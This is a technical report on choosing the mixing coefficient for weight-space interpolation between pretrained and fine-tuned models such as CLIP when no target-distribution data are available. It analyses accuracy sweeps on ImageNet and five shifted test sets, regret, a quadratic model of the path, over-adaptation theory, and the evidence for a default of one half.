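# Choosing the mixing coefficient for weight interpolation without data from the target distribution

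## What the mixing coefficient does and what is known when it is set

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks of the same shape by taking a weighted average of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Practitioners use it mostly to counter a side effect of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model usually beats the pretrained model it started from on the kind of data it was tuned on, but often does worse on other kinds of data. Averaging the two models can keep most of the improvement and reverse much of the decline. The mixing coefficient α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fine-tuned model's share of the average. The best α depends on the inputs the model will receive in use, but practitioners often have to choose it before seeing any of them.

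### Fine-tuning and the robustness it costs

Pretraining is the first, long stage of training, on a large, general dataset. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the model used in most of the measurements on this question. Its pretraining data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. During training, the encoders receive a batch of images and captions and learn to produce similar vectors for true pairs and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs.

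A CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. One writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog"), runs the captions through the text encoder, and assigns each image the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way. The caption vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, so the pretrained model already has a final layer and can be averaged with a fine-tuned classifier.

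Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller labelled dataset from the application. It can change every weight (end-to-end fine-tuning) or only the final linear classifier. The distribution of the fine-tuning data is called the reference distribution, and the practitioner can normally hold some of these data back for validation.

Radford and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning can lower accuracy on images from other sources. Fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy over seven test sets drawn from different sources. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.7 points on four of the seven and clearly improved on only one, a close copy of ImageNet's own test set. When they fitted classifiers to one to 128 images per class, CLIP's robustness advantage shrank as the number of images grew.

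Fine-tuning every weight reduces accuracy on shifted data more. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, end-to-end on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, while its average over five shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. For the smaller ViT-B/16, the average fell from 58.1% to 53.8%, and the largest drop on a single set was from 49.8% to 36.7%.

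How much robustness remains after fine-tuning depends on the model and on how robustness is measured. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models lose robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet but stay clearly more robust than models without CLIP pretraining. By contrast, *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model pretrained on LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, was far less robust than models pretrained on ImageNet alone.

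### The formula

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT (short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. First fine-tune as usual. Then average each weight of the result with the same weight of the pretrained model:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

θ₀ denotes all the weights of the pretrained model, and θ₁ all the weights of the fine-tuned model. The formula gives the pretrained model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. These two models are the endpoints, and the models between them form the interpolation path.

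Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (0.20, −0.50) after pretraining and (0.60, −0.70) after fine-tuning. With α = 0.25, the first weight becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30, and the second becomes 0.75 × (−0.50) + 0.25 × (−0.70) = −0.55. Each weight is a quarter of the way from its pretrained value to its fine-tuned value. With α = 0.5, the weights are (0.40, −0.60).

When fine-tuning has changed only the linear classifier, averaging the weights gives exactly the same class scores as averaging the two models' scores. This equivalence does not hold for end-to-end fine-tuning, because the network is not linear in its weights. It is a little surprising that averaging the weights still works, since averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives accuracy no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues point to the shared starting point, since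 fine-tuning begins at θ₀ and accuracy stays high along the straight line from there to θ₁. They leave the exact shape of the error surface as an open problem.

The formula also requires every weight to have a counterpart in the other model. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied it to models fine-tuned on bird images, but had to leave out two of its own methods because they add tokens and gates that the pretrained model lacks. For pretrained models without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trained a linear classifier on the frozen network to create a substitute endpoint.

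Unlike a new learning rate or number of epochs, a new α can be tested without another fine-tuning run. It takes one pass of arithmetic over the stored weights and one evaluation. Wortsman and colleagues tested 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, on a single fine-tuned model. The finished model is also no slower than either parent, since it has one set of weights. Some variants have too many coefficients to search this way. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), which works with models of molecules, gives each layer its own coefficient, and a twelve-layer network with 21 candidate values per layer has far too many combinations to try one by one. The paper suggests gradient descent on a validation loss as a way to set the coefficients.

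Papers differ on which model's weights α multiplies. Most follow Wortsman and colleagues and apply it to the fine-tuned model. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* applies it to the pretrained model, so an α of 0.9 in that paper is 0.1 in the convention above. The two conventions agree at 0.5, so the difference is easy to miss until someone copies a tuned value. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking which model it gets at α = 0. The word "target" can also mislead. Wortsman and colleagues often use "target distribution" for the data they fine-tune on, which this report calls the reference distribution. Here, the target shift is the changed distribution in deployment.

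### ImageNet and its five shifts

Most published comparisons use ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the reference, and the same five test sets as shifts:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of ImageNet's test set, following the original procedure closely.
- ImageNet-R has renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet Sketch has sketches in place of photographs.
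- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs from 200 classes that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong.

Researchers call these shifts natural because they come from where and how people collected the images, not from noise or contrast changes added afterward. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still uses the suite, testing interpolated fine-tuned CLIP models on the same five datasets. However, these datasets cover only a small part of what can change in deployment. All five keep ImageNet's classes, and zero-shot CLIP already does well on them. Wortsman and colleagues also tried satellite images and camera-trap photographs, which are harder for zero-shot CLIP, with scores below 30%.

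### Four states of information

Evaluating a candidate α takes little compute, but it requires data. Practitioners face four situations, depending on what data they have, and results from one do not carry over to another.

In the case with the least information, the practitioner has only the two endpoints and held-out examples from the fine-tuning distribution, also called the reference distribution. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* chose α this way for CLIP on Camelyon, a medical imaging dataset for detecting tumours. It tried 0, 0.5 and 1 and kept the value with the best validation accuracy on the reference distribution, which was 1. Among these values, 1 also gave the best accuracy on the shifted data. But zero-shot CLIP scored about 50% on this task, close to chance, and an endpoint that inaccurate has little to contribute to an average.

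Some practitioners also have substitute shifts, meaning labelled data that differ from the reference set but do not come from the target. Research on domain generalization, the study of models that must work on unseen kinds of data, has used such data for years. *OoD-Bench* (2021) selects models on a validation set that matches neither the training nor the test distribution. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside one environment for model selection, to imitate knowing a little about places closer to the deployment site. A practitioner can also create a substitute by leaving out part of the training data. In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes, a researcher trains once for each source of data, holding that source back for testing. Choosing α this way takes a lot of compute,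 because each held-out source needs its own fine-tuning run.

Sometimes unlabelled inputs from the target distribution are available, as when a model is already in use. Accuracy can't be measured without labels, so a selection rule has to use some other signal. Döbler's *Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling* proposes AdaWiSE, which looks for the α that minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on incoming data. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the method in effect favours the mixture with the most confident predictions.

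Researchers with labelled target data can tune α in the ordinary way, by evaluating each candidate value and keeping the best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* calls this the oracle and does not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* cites a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that most of the gains from domain generalization methods on a coloured version of a handwritten-digit dataset vanish once researchers stop selecting on the test environment.

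Only the first two states count as having no target data. Unlabelled inputs are an intermediate case. The practitioner does not have to label them, but they reveal something about the target, and a rule that needs them cannot set α before the first inputs arrive. A rule that uses only the two sets of weights belongs with the first state, and uses even less information than that state allows.

The fourth state is easy to overlook in published tables. In Wortsman and colleagues' results, the "optimal α" is chosen separately for each column to maximise the score on that column's labelled test set, so a row of these figures mixes several values of α and doesn't describe a single model that anyone could deploy. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), on a model that retrieves images of clothing, says openly that it chose α on its evaluation benchmarks, and argues that there is little risk of overfitting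 with one number to tune and both endpoints fixed. That is a fair answer to the worry about noise, but it doesn't help someone whose target is missing from the benchmarks.

### Regret

A common yardstick makes these rules comparable. For a distribution D, the regret of a chosen value α̂ is the best accuracy anywhere on the interpolation path minus the accuracy at the chosen point, in percentage points:

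regret(α̂) = max over α of Acc_D(α) − Acc_D(α̂)

For the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, accuracy on ImageNet-A peaks at 54.6% along the interpolation path. At α = 0.5, the value that Wortsman and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the target, accuracy is 52.2%, a regret of 2.4 points.

Computing regret requires labelled target data, so researchers can use it to evaluate a rule afterwards, but practitioners cannot use it to choose α. Regret also compares a choice only with other points on the same path, so a badly fine-tuned model can have zero regret and still perform poorly. When results are averaged over several shifts, the regret of the average is smaller than the average of the regrets. For the ViT-B/16 model at α = 0.5, the mean regret over the five shifts is about 1.0 point when each shift is compared with its own best α, but 0.5 when all five are compared with the single α that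 is best for their average. Papers that report only the second figure make a fixed α look better than it would to a user who faces only one of the five shifts.

### Three aims

Regret depends on which accuracy one wants to maximise, and there are at least three reasonable candidates. Wortsman and colleagues' 2021 sweep of the ViT-B/16 model shows that they peak at different values of α.

The usual aim is the best average accuracy, but the α that achieves it depends on how the average is weighted. Accuracy averaged over the five shifts alone peaks at α = 0.40. If ImageNet gets half the weight and the five shifts share the other half, the peak moves to between 0.50 and 0.55. Choosing the weights amounts to guessing how often each kind of input will occur.

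Someone who cannot make that guess may prefer the best worst case. Maximising the lowest of the five accuracies gives α = 0.35, though its lead over 0.40 is too small to mean much. Raw accuracy is an awkward measure for this, since the dataset with the lowest accuracy may just be the hardest one. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* instead maximises the smallest margin over two baseline models across its benchmarks. The worst case can also be a subgroup within a single dataset, such as a region or a group of people. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that selecting on average validation accuracy can do significantly worse than selecting on worst-group accuracy.

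The third aim is to maximise shifted accuracy while limiting the loss of reference accuracy. It suits an organisation that wants to keep most of what its model gained from fine-tuning. The best α depends on the baseline used to measure the loss. If ImageNet accuracy must not fall below that of the fine-tuned endpoint, the best permitted value is α = 0.50. If it must stay within 0.1 points of the highest ImageNet accuracy on the path, the best permitted value is 0.65, and average shifted accuracy is 61.4% instead of the 63.5% available at 0.40.

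This is the only one of the three aims that a practitioner without target data can partly check, because held-out reference data can show whether a value of α meets the limit on reference accuracy. Choosing among the values that meet it still requires an assumption about how shifted accuracy changes with α.

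## How accuracy changes along the path, and why reference data cannot locate the best point

As α rises from 0 to 1, accuracy usually climbs, levels off and then falls, and it peaks at different values of α for different test sets. Wortsman and colleagues published the full numbers in 2021 for a ViT-B/16 CLIP model that they fine-tuned end-to-end on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent at steps of 0.1, plus three rows for other values of α where some columns peak. The columns for the five shifts are ordered from the highest peak α to the lowest, and bold marks each column's highest accuracy across all 21 values of α in the sweep.

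| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 77.6 | 58.1 |
| 0.10 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 79.4 | 60.8 |
| 0.20 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 54.2 | **80.1** | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 53.1 | 57.4 | **54.6** | **80.1** | 63.0 |
| 0.30 | 78.9 | 70.6 | 53.6 | 57.5 | **54.6** | **80.1** | 63.3 |
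| 0.40 | 80.5 | 72.1 | **54.1** | **57.7** | 53.8 | 79.6 | **63.5** |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 | 78.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.60 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 61.9 |
| 0.65 | **82.6** | 73.1 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 48.9 | 76.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.70 | **82.6** | **73.2** | 52.4 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 75.2 | 60.6 |
| 0.75 | **82.6** | 73.1 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.80 | 82.5 | 72.8 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 44.6 | 72.7 | 58.9 |
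| 0.90 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 51.7 | 40.9 | 69.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.00 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 53.8 |

ImageNet accuracy is highest from α = 0.65 to 0.75, while mean accuracy across the distribution shifts is highest at 0.40. Among the individual shifts, ImageNetV2 peaks at 0.70, Sketch and ObjectNet at 0.40, ImageNet-A at 0.25 to 0.30, and ImageNet-R at 0.20 to 0.30. These peaks are best treated as regions, since a difference of 0.1 points on a test set of 10,000 images is only ten images. But differences that small cannot explain the gap between the ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A peaks, because moving α from 0.30 to 0.70 gains 2.6 points on ImageNetV2 and loses 7.2 on ImageNet-A.

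Accuracy peaks closer to the fine-tuned end of the path on test sets where fine-tuning helped more. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 9.0 points, and the peak there is well towards the fine-tuned end. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A by 12.0 and 13.1 points, and both peak in the first third of the path. Accuracy on Sketch and ObjectNet changed much less, and both peak a little before the middle.

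In every column, accuracy is higher at some intermediate α than at either endpoint. Wortsman and colleagues also compare the path with a simple baseline that sends each input at random to one of the two models, choosing the fine-tuned one with probability α. The baseline's expected accuracy changes linearly with α between the endpoint accuracies. On ImageNet-A at α = 0.5, it would be 43.3%, while the averaged model scores 52.2%. On ImageNet and all five shifts, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the baseline at every α.

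Part of the reason is that the two models tend to be confident about different inputs. The evidence comes from the simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the linear classifier, so averaging weights is the same as averaging class scores. The model with the bigger gap between its highest and second-highest class scores has more influence on the average. That was the pretrained model under most of the shifts and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. When the two models disagreed, the average at α = 0.5 matched the pretrained model's answer more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shift except ImageNetV2.

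### Do the peaks move with the model?

The same appendix has three more sweeps, for a larger model and for fine-tuning that changes only the classifier. The peaks are:

| Model and fine-tuning | Best α on ImageNet | Best α on mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 0.65–0.75 | 0.40 |
| ViT-B/16, classifier only | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, end-to-end | 0.60–0.70 | 0.35 |
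| ViT-L/14@336px, classifier only | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50 |

In all four, the shifts favour a smaller α than ImageNet does, but the distance between the two peaks ranges from about 0.3 to 0.55. For ViT-B/16, changing how the model was fine-tuned moved the ImageNet peak up by about 0.2 and the shift peak slightly down. So a rule such as "find the ImageNet peak and subtract 0.3" would not carry over even between two versions of the same model. (For a ViT-B/16 ensemble, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, report peaks at 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the shifts.)

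For the larger end-to-end model, the individual shifts peak in much the same order. ImageNet-R peaks at 0.20 to 0.30, ObjectNet at 0.25 to 0.30, ImageNet-A at 0.25 to 0.35, and Sketch at 0.35 to 0.40. ImageNetV2 again peaks last, but at 0.50 instead of 0.70. Its curve is very flat near the top, and accuracy at 0.65 is still within 0.2 points of the maximum.

More recent papers tend to test one or two values of α instead of a whole path, so they show that intermediate points can still be better than the fine-tuned endpoint but not which point is best. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, α = 0.5 raised the score of a model fine-tuned from DFN5B H/14, a newer relative of CLIP, from 71.6 to 82.3 on a held-out bird dataset. Its score on the birds it was tuned on went from 91.1 to 91.5. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports robustness gains from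 the same kind of averaging in object detectors for infrared images.

### A quadratic model of the path

A simple formula helps in reasoning about these curves. Let L_D(α) be the error rate on distribution D in percentage points, that is, 100 minus accuracy. Suppose that

L_D(α) = c_D + ½·κ_D·(α − α_D)²

Here α_D is the best mixing coefficient for D, c_D is the error rate at that point, and κ_D measures how sharply the curve bends. The parabola is only an illustration. Real curves may not have this shape, though most smooth curves are roughly parabolic near their minimum.

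In this model, the regret of a chosen value α̂ is ½·κ_D·(α̂ − α_D)², so doubling the distance from the best α makes the regret four times as large. For ViT-B/16, a parabola with its minimum at 0.40 and κ = 60 fits the mean over the five shifts quite well. It gives a loss of 2.7 points at both α = 0.10 and α = 0.70, where the sweep has 2.7 and 2.9. The fit is less exact at the ends, with 4.8 against an actual 5.4 at α = 0, and 10.8 against 9.7 at α = 1. With this κ, an α that is 0.1 from the best value loses 0.3 points, one that is 0.2 away loses 1.2, and one that is 0.4 away loses 4.8.

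Now suppose a fraction w of inputs will come from distribution A and the rest from distribution B. The error on the mixture is w·L_A(α) + (1 − w)·L_B(α). Its slope is zero where

w·κ_A·(α − α_A) + (1 − w)·κ_B·(α − α_B) = 0

and solving for α gives

α* = [w·κ_A·α_A + (1 − w)·κ_B·α_B] / [w·κ_A + (1 − w)·κ_B]

The best α for a mixture is therefore a weighted average of the best values for its parts. A part gets more weight if it is more common or if its curve bends more sharply. An equal mix of ImageNet and the five shifts provides a check. ImageNet's peak is near 0.70, and its κ is about 50 on the side toward the shifts' peak. The formula gives (50 × 0.70 + 60 × 0.40)/110, or about 0.54. In the sweep, accuracy on this mixture peaks between 0.50 and 0.55.

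The model also gives a formula for where a peak should be, given only the two endpoints. Substituting α = 0 and α = 1 into the parabola and subtracting gives

α_D = ½ + [Acc_D(1) − Acc_D(0)] / κ_D

If fine-tuning leaves accuracy on D unchanged, the best α is one half. The best α moves towards 1 if fine-tuning raises that accuracy, and towards 0 if it lowers it. The next table applies this to both end-to-end sweeps, using κ = 60.

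| Test set | ViT-B/16: formula | ViT-B/16: actual | ViT-L/14: formula | ViT-L/14: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.72 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.70 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.30 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Sketch | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35–0.40 |
| ObjectNet | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25–0.30 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.28 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25–0.35 |

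The close match for ViT-B/16 is limited evidence for the formula, because κ = 60 came from that same sweep. ViT-L/14 is a fairer test. For that model, the formula puts the test sets in nearly the right order, but its predicted α is too high for four of the five shifts, by up to about 0.14. A target's best α therefore seems to depend mostly on how much better or worse the fine-tuned model is than the pretrained one on that target, which someone without labelled target data does not know.

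On ImageNet-A, the parabola fits poorly far from the peak at α = 0.30. Accuracy drops 17.9 points from the peak to α = 1 and only 4.8 from the peak to α = 0, mostly because α = 1 is much further from the peak. At equal distances the curve is nearly symmetric, with 49.8% at α = 0 and 50.0% at α = 0.60. But a parabola centred on 0.30 that loses 4.8 points by α = 0 would lose about 26 points by α = 1, giving an accuracy of 28.5% instead of the actual 36.7%. Beyond α = 0.80 the real curve stops bending and falls by about two points per step of 0.05.

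ImageNet accuracy also falls unevenly on either side of its peak, dropping 2.1 points when the coefficient is 0.3 too low and 1.3 points when it is 0.3 too high. A single κ also hides differences between test sets, since the curvature of ImageNet-A accuracy near its peak is nearly twice what κ = 60 implies. The parabola is good enough for estimating how much accuracy is lost to a moderate error in the coefficient, but not for predicting accuracy at an endpoint from measurements near the peak.

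### Over-adaptation: why the fine-tuned endpoint is not best even on reference data

Even on ImageNet, the data it was tuned on, the fine-tuned model is not the most accurate model on the path. Averaging in some of the pretrained weights adds 1.3 points. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call this over-adaptation. They argue that fine-tuning learns real information about the new task but also fits some of the noise in its training examples. Averaging shrinks both, and a little of it helps more by reducing the noise than it hurts by losing information.

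The analysis uses linear regression with more parameters than examples, with one task representing pretraining and another fine-tuning. Each task's true weights are the sum of a shared part and a random part specific to that task. The pretrained solution is the set of weights with the smallest norm that fits the pretraining data exactly. Fine-tuning then moves to the nearest weights that fit the new data exactly, including its noise. A second version adds a penalty λ for moving away from the pretrained weights, which stands in for stopping training early.

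Let ζ be the variance of the fine-tuning task's own part of the weights and σ² the variance of the noise in its labels. With abbreviations for the paper's longer matrix expressions, the expected squared error on new fine-tuning data, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is approximately

R(α) ≈ ζ·(A − 2Bα + Cα²) + σ²·V·α²

A stands for everything specific to the new task that there is to learn, B and C for how much of it the training examples reveal, and V for how strongly label noise gets into the weights. The term with ζ is the bias, the error from having learned too little, and it falls as α rises. The term with σ² is the variance, the error from fitted noise, and it grows with α². The error is therefore a parabola in α, as in the illustration above, but here the shape follows from the assumptions. Its minimum is at

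α* = ζB / (ζC + σ²V)

When fine-tuning fits its data exactly, B and C are equal and the formula becomes α* = 1/(1 + σ²V/(ζB)). This is below 1 whenever there is any label noise. If the noise term σ²V is half the signal term ζB, the best α is 0.67. Noisier labels lower the best α, and a larger difference between the two tasks raises it.

α* also depends on the penalty λ. It rises as λ grows from zero and reaches 1 when λ = σ²/(nζ), where n is the number of training examples. At that point fine-tuning already includes enough shrinkage that averaging can't improve accuracy on the fine-tuning task any further. On this account, a reference peak well below α = 1 is a sign that fine-tuning went too far. The sweeps by Wortsman and colleagues fit this loosely. ImageNet accuracy peaked at α = 0.80 to 0.95 when they fine-tuned only the classifier, which has far fewer weights that can fit noise, and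 at 0.60 to 0.75 when they fine-tuned end to end. But the two kinds of fine-tuning differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't test the theory.

The theory also predicts that the α that minimises the sum of the pretraining and fine-tuning errors is half of α*. The quadratic model's mixture formula gives the same result when the two tasks have equal weights and equal curvature and the pretraining task's best α is 0. For ImageNet, which peaks at 0.70, the prediction would be 0.35, but the mixture of ImageNet and its shifts peaks at 0.50 to 0.55. The likely reason is that the five shifts are a poor match for the theory's pretraining task. The pretrained model is already nearly perfect on that task, whereas all five shifts have their best α at 0.20 or higher.

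The derivation makes strong assumptions about the data, the tasks and the pretrained model. It assumes that the inputs have a few directions with large variance and many with small variance, and that many directions are absent from the fine-tuning data. The difference between the tasks must be large enough relative to the noise, and the pretrained model must generalise well despite fitting its training data exactly. To connect this to real networks, Hao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so the network behaves almost as if it were linear in its weights. The theory is also about squared error, not image classification accuracy.

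Their experiments with language models show an effect in the same direction. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses, and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. With a penalty on the size of the weights, averaging with the pretrained model raised the score from 5.84 to 5.96 for Llama, from 6.81 to 7.10 for Qwen2 and from 6.59 to 6.83 for Gemma. Five repeats with different random seeds on the Llama model had a standard deviation of 0.06, so its gain is modest, while the gains for the other two models look more reliable. The researchers chose the coefficient using 600 questions that GPT-4 had written to resemble MT-Bench, so the scores don't show how well someone could choose it without such data.

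The best α can also change with the measure, even when the test data stay the same. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) averaged an early fine-tuning checkpoint with the last one and tested the results on mathematics problems. They measured Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. For a problem that the model solves with probability ρ, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one problem and never the other. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first model reaches about 94% and the second stays at 50%.

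Longer fine-tuning raised Pass@1 but made the models more like the all-or-nothing case, so Pass@k for larger k peaked earlier in training. Some averages had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. Dang and colleagues also describe this in terms of bias and variance, but their variance is the variation in error rate across problems, which is unrelated to label noise in the theory above. Both accounts explain why an average can beat its endpoints, but neither includes a shifted target as a separate distribution, so neither can be used to find the best α for one.

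### Why no rule based on reference data is right for every target

A rule that sets α using only the two endpoints and held-out reference data gives the same α whenever those inputs are the same, even if the target distributions differ. For the ViT-B/16 model, the best α is 0.70 on images like those in ImageNetV2 and 0.25 to 0.30 on images like those in ImageNet-A. The endpoints and the ImageNet validation data are the same in both cases, so the rule cannot choose the best α for both.

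A compromise keeps the regret small on both targets in this case. In the quadratic model, if the two accuracy curves have the same curvature κ, the value halfway between their peaks minimizes the larger of the two regrets, which is then κ·(α_A − α_B)²/8. With peaks at 0.30 and 0.70 and κ = 60, this is 1.2 points. This unavoidable regret would be larger if the peaks were farther apart or the curves sharper. In the actual sweep, the best compromise is α = 0.40, with a regret of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 0.8 on ImageNet-A. Choosing α at random would not help, since any spread in the choice adds to the expected regret in the quadratic model. Finding the compromise requires labelled data from both targets.

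In principle, the best point can be anywhere on the path, even if the practitioner also has unlabelled target inputs. Suppose the target inputs never occur in the reference distribution and the models along the path label them differently. If the true labels match the predictions of the model at α = 0.3, that model is 100% accurate and 0.3 is a best value, and the same reasoning applies to α = 0.7. The reference data and the unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases. This example is contrived, but it shows that ruling out either case requires an assumption about how the target relates to the reference data.

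In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that knowing the reference distribution completely, and how often each input occurs in the target, is not always enough to work out a classifier's accuracy on the target. Without further assumptions about the classifier, we can work out this accuracy only if that knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possibility for how target labels depend on inputs. No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift.

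In one example, two classes each produce a bell-shaped cluster of numbers, and the numbers from one cluster have become more common in the target. One explanation is covariate shift, in which the inputs have changed but the relation between a number and its probable class has not. Another is label shift, in which one class has become more common but each class still produces the same kinds of numbers. Both explanations fit everything that is known, yet they imply different error rates for any classifier, so a method that gives the right error rate under one must be wrong under the other.

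This theorem is about estimating accuracy, but choosing α only requires knowing which point on the path is best. If a shift lowered every model's accuracy by ten points, reference data would overestimate target accuracy by ten points but still identify the best α. So the theorem alone doesn't show that reference data can't locate the best point. The sweep shows that real shifts change the order of the models as well as their accuracy. On ImageNet, α = 0.70 beats α = 0.30 by 3.7 points, but on ImageNet-A it loses by 7.2.

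*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) studies when reference data alone can guarantee good performance on a target, for models that first map inputs to features. The reference data must be rich enough that every feature map that is best for classifying them also brings reference and target inputs together in the right way. For interpolation, the equivalent condition would be that any α with top reference accuracy is also good on the target. ImageNet does not meet this condition for the ViT-B/16 path. The models at α = 0.50 and α = 0.95 both score 81.7% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A one scores 52.2% and the other 38.8%.

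Choosing fine-tuning settings raises the same problem. Wortsman and colleagues found that, after ten epochs of training, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, while accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. They concluded that reference data alone do not reliably reveal such differences. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when α is chosen on reference data, using a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. One α chosen on ImageNet validation data gave a mean accuracy of 51.0% over the five shifts. Choosing α separately for each shift, using that shift's test labels, gave 55.0%.

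The missing information also matters for datasets further from ImageNet. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) tested weight averaging at α = 0.5 with several fine-tuning methods. Averaging improved every method on DomainNet, which contains images in different styles and on which zero-shot CLIP is strong. The methods did better without averaging on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs on which zero-shot CLIP is weak. Yet Wortsman and colleagues had found that α = 0.5 beat their own fine-tuned model by 6.2 points under iWildCam's shift.

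The two papers started from different fine-tuned models, which may be enough to reverse the result. In the quadratic model, α = 0.5 beats α = 1 only if the target's best α is below 0.75. By the endpoint formula with κ = 60, this requires the fine-tuned model to be less than 15 points better than the pretrained one on the target. This κ comes from ImageNet and could be quite different for camera-trap photographs, so 15 points is a rough guide at best. But if the gap is near the threshold, whether α = 0.5 beats α = 1 would depend on details of fine-tuning that have little to do with which dataset is the target.

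## Using a fixed default such as one half

The simplest selection rule ignores data and uses the same α every time. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for practitioners with no domain knowledge, because it was close to the best value in a range of their experiments. They leave finding the best α for a particular target to future work. Later papers often adopt this value without a search, and *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* uses it unless otherwise stated.

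### The evidence for one half

In support of the recommendation, Wortsman and colleagues report that the best α beats 0.5 by only 0 to 0.4 points on ImageNet and its five shifts. That range describes one particular average, in which ImageNet counts for half and the five shifts together for the other half. Their full comparison gives the regret of α = 0.5 on each test set separately, and many of those figures are larger:

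| CLIP model and fine-tuning | ImageNet | Worst of the five shifts | Mean of five shifts | ImageNet and shifts, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, classifier only | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, end-to-end | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, classifier only | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The last column makes one half look better than it is, because in all four sweeps accuracy peaks above 0.5 on ImageNet and at or below 0.5 on the shifts. A user who cares only about ImageNet or only about one shift loses more, up to 1.8 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on a single shift. These losses are still small compared with the accuracy lost by using the fine-tuned model alone. On ImageNet-A, the shift with the 2.4-point regret, α = 0.5 is 15.5 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model.

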